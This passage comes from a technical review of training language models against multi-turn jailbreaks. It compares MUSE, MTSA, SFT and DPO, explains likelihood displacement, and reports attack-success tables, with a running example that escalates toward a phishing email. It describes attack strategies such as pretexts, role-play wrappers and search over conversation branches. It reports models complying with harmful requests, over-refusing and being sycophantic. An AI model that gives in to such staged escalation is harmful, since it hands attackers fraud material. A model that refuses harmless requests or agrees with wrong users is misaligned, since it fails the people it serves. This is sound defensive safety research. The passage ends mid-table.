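Each new pair contains a single question with no earlier conversation, but the new model also did better in five-turn attacks by a program trained to imitate the human attackers in Ganguli and colleagues' dialogues. Its safety score still fell with each turn. Zhang and colleagues see this smooth decline as a good sign because other well-aligned models show it too, but it also means that the attacks became more effective as the conversation went on. The opening questions for this test came from the same pool as the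 training questions, and the researchers don't say whether they kept the two sets separate.

The attacker in the five-turn test had not produced the training pairs, which is a strength of the experiment, but the judging was less independent. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions, selected the failures and wrote the corrections. About 20,000 of the 113,593 pairs used to train the reward model that scored the tests also came from GPT-3.5's ratings of answers to the same 24,250 questions. If GPT-3.5 consistently missed some kind of harm, the DPO data would lack those failures, and the reward model might miss them in the tests too.

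### Why the choice of turn matters

With longer dialogues, the builder has to decide which turn to correct. In the phishing dialogue, a pair at the last turn, with $c_4$ chosen over $a_4$, teaches the model to stop partway. It doesn't directly train the model to respond differently at the third turn, so a user could still get the opening paragraph.

In a pair at the third turn, the context ends with $u_3$, the request for an opening paragraph for a staff training course. The chosen response, $c_3$, might offer a paragraph on how to recognise phishing emails. To learn this preference usefully, the model has to connect the request with the one it just refused. The pair never gives the model a half-written phishing email to continue, so it might not help against a user who pastes in an opening paragraph from elsewhere and asks the model to finish it.

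In the first turn, the model's general answer helped the attacker by establishing the topic, but replacing it with a refusal would teach the model to over-refuse. A method that corrects early turns therefore needs rules for selecting turns and for deciding how strict each correction should be.

### Selecting risky turns by search

*MUSE* selects turns with a search program that tries many versions of a conversation, branching at each turn into different next questions. After each turn, the program asks the model the attacker's real question outright, to see whether the conversation so far has made it willing to answer. GPT-4o scores the answer from 1 to 10 for safety, and a score below 5 counts as a successful attack. The risk of a turn is then

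$$\text{risk} = \frac{Q}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of times that the search passed through the turn and $Q$ is the number of those attempts that succeeded. Suppose the search passed through the third turn of the phishing dialogue 20 times, and 14 of the attempts ended in success. The risk of that turn is 0.7. If this is above a threshold $\tau$, the turn goes into the dataset even if the response there was harmless.

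The paper's appendix gives $\tau$ as 5, which can't be correct for a ratio that never exceeds 1. It may be a misprint for 0.5 or a mix-up with the cutoff for GPT-4o's scores. Either way, another team could not repeat the selection from the description alone.

The context of a preference pair ends with the message the attacker sent if the pair comes from a risky turn, and with the attacker's real question if it comes from a successful attack. In the phishing dialogue, the context of a successful-attack pair would end with a plain request for an email that imitates a bank, rather than "Good, now finish it". Such a pair teaches the model to refuse an open request after a long friendly conversation, which is useful but easier than recognising the harm in $u_4$.

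*MUSE* generates the corrections through what it calls self-reflection, in which a model is given the conversation and the attacker's real question and prompted to write a safer response to the latest message. The model in training sees only the conversation. It can learn to recognize evidence of the attacker's goal when the conversation contains good evidence, as it does by $u_3$. At $u_1$ that evidence is missing, so the pair mainly teaches the model to respond cautiously to an ordinary question.

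The team generated all the pairs by attacking Llama-3-8B with questions from BeaverTails, then used the pairs to train three models. The table gives attack success rates on questions from HarmBench, a separate collection. CoA and ActorAttack are multi-turn attacks that other researchers designed.

| Model | Training | CoA | ActorAttack | MUSE's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 11.0% | 14.0% | 36.0% |
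| | Standard DPO | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| | MUSE | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | None | 11.0% | 13.0% | 44.5% |
| | Standard DPO | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| | MUSE | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 39.0% | 57.0% | 78.5% |
| | Standard DPO | 20.0% | 38.5% | 54.5% |
| | MUSE | 16.5% | 14.5% | 47.5% |

For the two Llama models, standard DPO accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The rates are all multiples of 0.5 points, which suggests there were 200 test questions. The difference between 3.5% and 1.5% would then be four questions. MUSE had a large advantage only against ActorAttack on Qwen, where the rate fell to 14.5%, compared with 38.5% for standard DPO.

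The team does not explain which pairs standard DPO used or whether it used the same number, so this advantage can't be confidently credited to the early-turn pairs. The paper's only ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, concerns the attack. It removes each of three ways of generating questions and measures how many attacks still succeed, so it doesn't test the value of correcting early turns.

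GPT-4o both selected the training turns and scored the tests. The team compared its judgements with those of three people on 500 responses and found 88.8% agreement. This figure may be slightly too high, because they justified the cutoff of 5 by showing that it gave the best agreement on the same responses. They did test with two outside attacks, which is better than relying on the attack that supplied the training data.

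The team did not test for over-refusal. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, but Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversations out of 10, fell from 7.14 to 6.96 with standard DPO and to 6.71 with MUSE. More evasive answers could explain the drop, but the team did not look into the cause.

### A direct test of early-turn pairs

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the pairs released by the *MUSE* team. The success rate of MUSE's own attack fell from 51.6% to 6.3%, but ActorAttack's fell only from 47.2% to 30.8%. In the original MUSE results for this model, ActorAttack's success rate had fallen more. The difference could have several explanations, since *Not All Turns Matter* used a different judge and 159 HarmBench questions. The paper also tested its own stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning,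 which still succeeded 50.9% of the time.

They built a new dataset using a more direct method for finding the turns that mattered. They deleted one earlier exchange from a successful attack, kept the attacker's final message and had the target model answer again. If the new answer was safe, they counted the deleted exchange as critical to the attack. In an analysis of successful attacks, 47.1% of the earlier turns were critical by this measure. Some of these turns may not have mattered, because a model can answer safely by chance on a second attempt.

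The correction depends on the original response. If the response was harmless by itself, the new version still answers the question but narrows its scope and mentions how someone could misuse the information. If the response was harmful, the new version is a refusal that offers a safe alternative. In the phishing dialogue, $a_1$ might become an explanation of how companies can protect their staff, while $a_4$ would become a refusal. This avoids training the model to refuse $u_1$. The researchers made 2,248 pairs with narrowed answers and 4,777 with refusals.

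He and colleagues then ran the ablation missing from *MUSE*, training the model with and without the milder pairs. They tested both versions with three multi-turn attacks: ActorAttack, MUSE's attack and their own. The average attack success rate was 9.01% with the milder pairs and 9.64% without them. With 159 questions per attack, that is about 43 successes versus 46 across the three attacks, a difference too small to show that correcting early turns made the model safer. The untrained model averaged 58.6%, so nearly all the improvement came from correcting the harmful responses.

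The milder pairs may also have improved accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The model scored 32.0% without them and 35.6% with them, compared with 34.2% for the original model. He and colleagues credit the pairs with avoiding unnecessary refusals too. This is plausible given how they wrote the pairs, but they report no refusal rates for harmless requests.

### Judging a response by how the conversation ends

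Another approach is to judge each response by the conversation that follows it. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a turn where the model responded harmfully, obtains an alternative response, and continues the conversation separately from each. A reward model scores the two finished conversations for both safety and helpfulness, and the response that led to the higher-scoring conversation becomes the chosen one.

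In the phishing dialogue, the conversation that continues from $a_3$ ends with a complete email and gets a low score. The one that continues from $c_3$ might end with the user trying another excuse and the model refusing again, which would score higher. The method can therefore penalise a response that looks harmless but makes a later failure likely. The scores also depend partly on chance, since either conversation could have gone differently.

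Guo and colleagues repeat this over three rounds. In each round, an attacker model holds conversations of up to five turns with the target model, covering 600 harmful goals. The training also uses 1,000 harmless prompts to preserve the target's usefulness. Because the target fails often in the beginning, the researchers at first create the alternatives by having failed responses rewritten with a safety prompt. In later rounds they sample the target repeatedly to get alternatives, so both responses in a pair are on-policy. They train both models on the results before the next round, so new attacks are aimed at the target's remaining weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, collected all their failed responses from one version of Zephyr.

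The attacker learns with DPO, but the target learns with a related loss. Let $\Delta$ be the expression in square brackets in the DPO loss, with the model at the start of the round as the reference model. Let $R^+$ and $R^-$ be the scores of the conversations that followed the chosen and rejected responses. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\Delta}{\eta} - (R^+ - R^-)\right)^2$$

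where $\eta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model can move in one round. DPO can always reduce its loss by making $\Delta$ larger. Here, the loss is smallest when $\Delta$ equals $\eta(R^+ - R^-)$, so a large difference between the endings calls for a large change and a small difference for a small one. If both conversations end equally badly, the best value of $\Delta$ is zero, which is where it starts. A pair with two unsafe responses should therefore do less damage than it would in DPO, provided that the reward model recognises both as unsafe.

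The results for Zephyr-7B-beta, the model that Zhang and colleagues had used, are as follows. All three columns are attack success rates.

| Stage | MTSA's attacker | ActorAttack | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.5% | 43.5% | 57.5% |
| Round 1 | 42.5% | 24.5% | 31.0% |
| Round 2 | 30.5% | 17.0% | 24.5% |
| Round 3 | 23.5% | 12.5% | 19.5% |

The first round brought more than half of the total improvement against each attack, but later rounds also helped. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was initially harder to attack, the success rate of MTSA's attacker fell from 50.5% to 24.0%. This attacker had trained alongside the target and generated its training conversations, so the target had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of it. The ActorAttack and Red Queen results are better evidence that the protection extends to unfamiliar attacks.

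Some of the harmful goals in the test may also have been used in training, though. AdvBench supplied 317 of the 2,073 goals available for training and all 200 used to test attacks, and Guo and colleagues do not say that they kept the two sets separate. They used the reward model to choose the training pairs but GPT-4o to score the test responses on a five-point scale, and they counted an attack as successful only if the response received the worst score.

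For comparison, they ran Zhang and colleagues' method on the same model for three rounds. This reduced the success rate of MTSA's attacker from 74.5% to 52.5%, a much smaller drop than with MTSA. Zephyr's MT-Bench score also fell from 6.76 to 6.35, whereas it was 6.78 after MTSA. The safety comparison is biased towards MTSA because only its target model had trained against that attacker.

The over-refusal results are confusing. In the main results, Zephyr's XSTest score falls from 0.283 to 0.231, where lower is better, but the accompanying discussion describes a 5.62% increase in wrongful refusals. If 0.283 is a share of prompts, the starting figure is also about ten times the 2.8% that Zhang and colleagues measured for the same model. Zhang and colleagues searched the responses for refusal phrases, while Guo and colleagues used GPT-4, which can also recognise partial refusals. This difference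 in method could explain some of the gap, and it makes comparing refusal rates between the two papers unreliable.

Continuing every conversation twice takes extra computation. Guo and colleagues counted about 20% more tokens for this method than for training only on the last turn, although fewer of them were in the more computationally intensive training step.

### What the rejected responses add

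Training on corrections can improve a model even without rejected responses, so a fair test of preference pairs needs an SFT model trained on the same corrections. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the *MUSE* team trained one. He and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 9.0% for their defence and 13.6% for an SFT defence, but the SFT defence was trained on a different dataset.

Guo and colleagues compared MTSA with SFT, DPO and a DPO variant called IPO. Their third-round model did best when judges compared each model's responses with the original model's for safety and helpfulness. They do not say whether the other methods also had three rounds of new conversations. If those methods trained only once on a fixed dataset, the advantage could come from the newer data as easily as from the loss.

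*X-Boundary* comes closer to such a test. It built its SFT and DPO data from the same multi-turn attacks and mixed each with twice as much ordinary instruction data. The DPO data also included rejected responses, but these came from DeepSeek. Comparing the two versions can therefore help show what harmful examples add to safe ones, but not what a model gains from training on its own failures.

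## Theory: what supervised training and DPO do with the same failure

If SFT and DPO use the same correction, they differ in that DPO also uses the rejected response. The gradients of the two losses show what the rejected response adds. A gradient lists how much a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss, and a training step moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

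### The two gradients

Take the phishing dialogue again, with the correction $c_4$ as $y^+$ and the failed response $a_4$ as $y^-$. The SFT loss on the correction is $-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, so each step moves the parameters in the direction

$$g^+ = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

which raises the log probability of the correction. The phishing email doesn't appear in this expression. It may still become less probable, because all the probabilities have to add up to one. At the first token of the reply, an SFT step raises the correction's token at the expense of all the others, and the likeliest of those lose the most. The rest of the email follows a different opening, so SFT changes it only as a side effect.

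The DPO gradient takes a little more work. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, goes through the derivation in full, but it comes down to this:

1. With $\Delta$ as before for the bracket in the DPO loss, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$.
2. The slope of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. With $u = \beta\Delta$, the gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ times the gradient of $\Delta$.
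3. The reference model never changes, so its two terms in $\Delta$ drop out.

A training step goes against the gradient, in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

where $g^-$ is the gradient of the failed response's log probability. The first term in the brackets is the SFT direction. The second pushes the log probability of the phishing email down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals one half for every pair when training starts, as *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) notes, and shrinks as $\Delta$ grows.

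Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO, explain the weight as a measure of how badly the model still ranks the two responses in a pair. They found that DPO without this weight could make the model degenerate. Bhardwaj and Poria penalized harmful responses without such a weight, and their model eventually stopped generating text.

However, the weight depends on how much the probability of each response has changed since the reference model, not on which response is now more probable. Suppose the reference model gave the phishing email a log probability 10 higher than the correction's, and training has just closed that gap. The two responses are now equally probable, but $\Delta$ is 10. With $\beta = 1$ the weight is about 0.00005, so training on this pair has practically stopped. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is still 0.27, and training continues. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO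 and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO can get stuck in such a region, where the loss keeps falling while the wrong response remains more probable. Red-team pairs seem especially prone to this problem, because a model that wrote the failed response itself probably gave it a fairly high probability to begin with.

### A falling loss and a less likely correction

Likelihood displacement can be severe even when the DPO loss is close to zero. Here is an example with $\beta = 0.1$:

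| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of chosen response | −20 | −25 |
| Log probability of rejected response | −10 | −45 |
| Scaled margin, $\beta\Delta$ | 0 | 3.0 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.049 |
| SFT loss on chosen response | 20 | 25 |

The log probability of the chosen response has fallen by 5 and that of the rejected response by 35, so $\Delta$ is 30 and the scaled margin is 3.0. The DPO loss is now close to zero, even though the chosen response is about 150 times ($e^5$) less likely than before. The same change would have increased the SFT loss.

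Further training would do little to repair this, because the weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.05. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, regard this as a serious weakness of DPO for safety. Once the safe response has become somewhat more likely relative to the harmful one, DPO does less to raise its probability, even if the model is still unlikely to give a safe answer.

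In the example, the two responses together had less than 0.01% of the probability even before training, which is normal for long texts because there are so many ways to word a reply. The model's behaviour therefore depends almost entirely on replies that are not in the pair. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO has no preference signal for a response that never appears in the dataset. The probability of such a response can still change, because it shares parameters with the responses that do appear. The fall in the chosen response does no harm if other refusals gain probability, but training has made the model less safe if harmful replies gain it.

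DPO often lowers the probability of chosen responses in this way. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a preference dataset from Anthropic and found that both responses lost probability while the gap between them grew. The probability shifted to outputs in which the model was already confident. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen responses also become less probable on test pairs the model never trained on. These losses tend to continue as training goes on. In one set of runs, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

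### Training a model to prefer No over Never

Researchers had attributed likelihood displacement to causes such as limited model capacity, long responses and interference between many training pairs. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen without any of these. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-token answers.

Each prompt gave a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked if the model would say it. After SFT on 1,000 such prompts, the researchers ran 100 steps of DPO on one of them, with $\beta = 0.1$. They repeated this up to ten times for each model and pair of answers, and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

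When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, even though both answers in the training pair were negative. By step 25, nearly all the gain had gone instead to "no" with a space in front of it, a different token with the same meaning.

Results for the other models were less dramatic. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and other spellings of "yes" replaced it. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement, and call it catastrophic when the probability moves to responses with a different meaning. When Gemma-2B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" had risen substantially by step 5 in all ten runs, and positive answers were among the top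 gainers in only a few. The experiment shows that DPO can make the opposite of the chosen answer more likely, but how often and for how long depends on the model.

### Why similar responses cause trouble

Razin and colleagues explain the effect through the model's embeddings. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token in its vocabulary also has its own list, called an unembedding. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results (the inner product), then converts the scores into probabilities.

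Suppose these lists have only two entries, the first for how negative a word is and the second for how ordinary it is. The numbers below are invented.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 |

DPO moves the hidden embedding towards the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never", which is (−1, 1). The last column gives the inner product of each token with this direction. "No" has gained 2 points relative to "Never", which is all the loss rewards, but "Yes" has gained 4 points relative to "No". Both answers in the pair are negative, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and what remains can point in a completely different direction. In Gemma-2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" had a length of only 0.16 along the direction of "No", compared with 3.14 at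 right angles to it.

Training also changes the unembeddings, which tends to raise the chosen token's probability, so the net change depends on which effect is larger. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen token's probability rises less, or falls more, when its unembedding aligns more with the rejected token's. The same happens when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align more with the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one.

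With longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position matter as well. This led the researchers to a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To calculate it, add up the model's hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response to get one list, $S^+$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $S^-$. The score is the inner product of $S^+$ and $S^-$, minus the inner product of $S^+$ with itself:

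$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response. A developer can calculate the score for a whole dataset before training by running the pairs through the model once.

The researchers tested the score on two public preference datasets. They ranked the pairs by CHES and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups, and with each step up in score they gained less or lost more. Results for the other dataset were similar. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses, so two responses can have similar wording without causing a problem for DPO.

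### What the theory leaves out

These proofs rest on several simplifications:

- They treat every hidden embedding as a separate parameter that training can change freely. In a real model, the embeddings all come from the same network, so changing one changes others.
- They assume infinitely small training steps and describe the change at one moment, not over a whole run.
- The main theorems cover a single training pair. The extension to many pairs covers only one-token responses.
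- The full formula for longer responses multiplies each inner product by a coefficient. The CHES score sets all of these to one, although on average only about 69% of them were even positive in the models and datasets tested.

The good predictions on real datasets suggest that the simplifications don't matter much for finding risky pairs. They matter more for predicting which replies will gain probability. Razin and colleagues say this is difficult in general for longer responses, so a high CHES score indicates a risk of displacement but not whether it will be benign or catastrophic.

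*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers a competing explanation for the falls, which it calls a "squeezing effect". When training pushes one token down, the scores of the others rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most. The effect is stronger when the rejected response is already improbable, and DPO keeps lowering its probability. If this is right, rejected responses from an uncensored model should be riskier than the trained model's own failures, because the trained model would rarely write them itself.

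Razin and colleagues reply that squeezing alone can't explain displacement. In a simplified model where the prompt's hidden embedding stays fixed, squeezing occurs, but they proved that the chosen response never loses probability because the upward push on it is strong enough to compensate. Displacement in this one-prompt, one-token setting also requires the hidden embedding to change. In a real model, both processes can happen at once, so the two explanations are compatible.

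### When safety training reduced refusals

The most worrying result came when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chatbots, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. They had each chatbot write two responses to every prompt they took from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests. An automatic judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals above other responses, used a reward model to break ties, and trained each chatbot with DPO on its own pairs.

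On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. After training, Llama wrote an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Before training, it had refused the same prompt twice in nearly the same words, and the reward model had ranked one refusal above the other.

Both models were fairly safe to begin with, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. These pairs resemble "No" and "Never". The reward model's preferences didn't cause the problem, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. However, the training settings may have made it worse. The researchers tested five learning rates, which control the size of each step, and used the largest at which the loss still fell. A smaller rate might have reduced refusals less. They also included no ordinary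 conversation, though that makes the drop in refusals more surprising, since nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

They then tried three remedies. One added an SFT term to the loss, so that training also raised the probability of the chosen response directly. Another kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. The third replaced the pairs with "gold" ones, made from various models' responses, which people had labelled as refusals or non-refusals. The table gives the average change in the log probability of the chosen responses.

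| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Fall prevented |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with SFT term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Fall prevented |

Filtering increased refusals more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. Presumably the models refused in different wording. A developer who watched only the log probability of the chosen responses would have rated the filtered run nearly as bad as the original. The measure is useful as a warning, but only the model's responses show whether displacement has done harm.

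The filter left roughly 18 of about 370 training pairs. Razin and colleagues report no run on an equally small random sample, so some of the filter's apparent benefit may have come from training less. However, they found that keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, and that keeping more brought back the fall in refusals. For a developer with few red-team dialogues, adding the SFT term may be more practical than discarding 85% of the pairs. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also found that chosen responses lost little probability when the loss included such a term, although it did not test the same loss without the term.

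### Which red-team pairs are at risk

A pair made from a failed dialogue usually differs from the pairs that caused this damage because it sets a correction against a harmful response, and the model should be able to tell these apart much more easily than two refusals. If so, the danger is greatest when a developer ranks two successful defences, for example to teach the model to refuse more politely. This is an inference from the theory, but Razin and colleagues' results for each type of pair allow a partial check.

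The evidence supports most of this. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs of two refusals. When the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, refusal rates fell about as much as they had with the full dataset. Training on the gold pairs, which all set a refusal against a non-refusal, did not cause this drop. That last comparison is confounded, because the gold responses came from other models and the learning rate was five times lower.

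The inference does not account for another finding in the same results, that refusal rates fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. In a red-team dataset, these would mostly be pairs of two failures, with the less harmful one marked as chosen. Displacement is a further reason to discard such pairs, as SafeDPO does.

In pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one, because a longer text adds more terms to the sum. A two-sentence refusal paired with a full phishing email fits this pattern. Razin and colleagues adjusted for length in the refusal experiment to avoid this bias, so their ranking by pair type doesn't show whether pairing a short refusal with a long failure is risky under the original score.

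Corrections also vary in how much they change the failed response. When Kobza and colleagues paired a vulnerable program with a repaired one, the two could share most of their lines. The model may represent two such programs very similarly, but only a CHES calculation would show whether it does.

Earlier dataset reports give the inference some support. Zhang and colleagues, He and colleagues, and the *MUSE* team all trained on safe responses paired with harmful ones, and attacks then succeeded less often. He and colleagues' milder pairs, in which both responses were harmless, did not make attacks more successful. Pairs of two acceptable responses are therefore not always damaging, at least when they make up a minority of the data. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement is universal, and they point out that developers have used DPO successfully on many models.

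### Why a large margin may not change the first word

Even without displacement, a model can learn to separate two fixed texts and still behave much as before. DPO calculates the probability of responses already in the dataset. In use, the model writes its own reply one token at a time, and the first few tokens largely determine whether it refuses.

Suppose the phishing email begins with "Here", which the model gives a probability of 90%, and continues for another 200 tokens. Training lowers the log probability of each later token by 0.15 and changes nothing else. The email's log probability falls by 30, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the scaled margin is 3.0 and the loss is 0.049, the same as in the earlier example. But the model still begins with "Here" 90% of the time, and a later token that had a probability of 0.95 now has 0.82, so it is still by far the most likely. If most of the email is that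 predictable, a model that always picks the most likely token could write it again almost word for word.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify this as a general problem in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. DPO adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens with equal weight, so the first few count for little in a long response. To find out how much these tokens matter, the researchers took 1,000 ordinary preference pairs, cut both responses off at various points, had models complete them and scored the results with a reward model. The difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses appeared within the first tokens and soon levelled off.

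To fix this, they cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. If a short refusal were paired with a long phishing email, this would keep the whole refusal but only the opening of the email. On general preference data, the method raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of a model based on Mistral-7B from 12.9% to 24.7%. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers. Results were mixed for models that had already been through chat training, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a harder test fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

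DPO can still change the first token. Each token's push is larger when the model is less certain about it, and Xiao and colleagues found that models are least certain near the beginning of a response. DPO will therefore often change the opening, but we can't tell from the margin whether it has.

In safety training, a larger margin can accompany worse behaviour. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, split 20,000 safety pairs into two halves by how unequally the model "understood" the two responses, which they estimated from how much the prompt reduced its uncertainty about each. DPO produced larger margins on the more unequal half, but Mistral-7B-Instruct did better on safety tests after training on the other half, by 1.28% on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and by 4% on XSTest. These differences are small, but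 a developer choosing between the two versions of the model by their margins would have picked the less safe one.

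## Experiments comparing supervised training with DPO

Researchers can find out what a rejected response adds by training two copies of a model on the same prompts and safe responses, one with SFT and the other with DPO. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

### One refusal, with and without a rejected response

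Models often refuse a harmful request stated plainly but comply when the same request comes inside a jailbreak, wording designed to get around safety training. Irpan and colleagues call the plain request the clean prompt and the disguised one the wrapped prompt. They used the model's refusal of the clean prompt to correct its failure on the wrapped one.

In the phishing dialogue, the clean prompt would be an undisguised request for an email that imitates a bank. If the model refuses, its refusal can serve as $c_4$, so nobody has to write one. The experiment used single prompts rather than conversations, and placed the harmful request inside a wrapper such as role play or a long list of harmless requests.

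They compared three kinds of training:

- **Fresh SFT** used the wrapped prompt as context and the model's own refusal as the target.
- **DPO** used the same context and the same refusal as the chosen response. The rejected response was the one that the model had given to the wrapped prompt.
- **Stale SFT** took its targets from the previous generation of models: Gemma 2 for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

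The harmful requests came from HarmBench. For each model, the researchers kept only cases where it refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples. They tried several learning rates for each method and picked the run with the best balance of safety and willingness to answer, measured on separate prompts.

In the table, the ClearHarm and WildguardTest figures are attack success rates on harmful requests in jailbreaks. The last two columns give the share of harmless prompts that look suspicious and that the model refused.

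| Model | Training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest refused | WildJailbreak refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 54.4% | 39.2% | 30.2% | 4.8% |
| | Fresh SFT | 2.1% | 16.8% | 32.6% | 7.8% |
| | DPO | 2.2% | 21.3% | 36.0% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 71.3% | 44.4% | 25.6% | 6.7% |
| | Fresh SFT | 3.5% | 17.4% | 27.9% | 9.5% |
| | DPO | 1.8% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 88.8% | 51.4% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
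| | Fresh SFT | 33.7% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| | DPO | 20.8% | 23.6% | 14.0% | 8.6% |
| | Stale SFT | 3.9% | 18.7% | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| | Fresh SFT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 7.0% | 10.6% |
| | DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 14.0% | 23.8% |
| | Stale SFT | 6.1% | 17.4% | 16.7% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| | Fresh SFT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
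| | DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 36.2% |
| | Stale SFT | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |

On both tests, DPO made the two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models harder to attack than fresh SFT did. Results for the smaller Gemma models were mixed, and on Gemini the two methods were nearly tied. All five models also refused more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after DPO than after fresh SFT. The gap was largest on Gemma 3 27B, at about 14 of the 105 prompts. On XSTest, with only 86 prompts, neither method was consistently better.

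The rejected responses therefore seem to have helped against attacks on the larger Gemma models, but also to have increased over-refusal. Part of this may come from how the researchers picked the runs. They note that other fresh SFT runs on Gemini lost less helpfulness but also gained less safety, so a different selection rule would have changed the table. The refusal figures are less certain than the attack figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged both, and on deliberately difficult cases the researchers agreed with it 91% of the time about harmful responses but only 79% about refusals.

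They also tried training on the rejected responses alone, using a relative of DPO called negative preference optimization, but could not get it to work despite much tuning. Bhardwaj and Poria's penalty on harmful responses had failed too. Failed responses may be much more useful when training contrasts them with corrected ones.

### Two ways a dataset goes stale

Irpan and colleagues distinguish two problems with reusing old responses. Specification staleness occurs when a developer changes its rules but the dataset still reflects the old ones. For example, if a developer decides that its model may now write sample phishing emails for verified security trainers, last year's refusals would still train the model to refuse. Capability staleness occurs when the responses come from a weaker model, so imitating them makes the new model worse.

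An archive of red-team dialogues can have both problems. Fresh SFT avoids specification staleness because the current model writes the target under the current rules, and the DPO pairs in this experiment have the same advantage. But this approach depends on the model handling the clean prompt well. Otherwise, the training would make the model consistently unsafe.

The jailbreak results give only weak evidence of capability staleness. Stale SFT protected both Gemma 3 models better than fresh SFT did, but also made them refuse more harmless prompts. It protected Gemini less well but led to fewer refusals on both sets of harmless prompts. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 1.6 points lower after stale SFT than after fresh SFT for both Gemma 3 models and 0.5 points lower for Gemini. One generation may not be enough for the responses to become seriously outdated.

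A second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Its stale targets were much older responses, from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The clean prompt was a multiple-choice question, and the wrapped prompt added that the user favoured an incorrect answer. The table shows the share of test questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer.

| Model | No training | Stale SFT | Fresh SFT | DPO |
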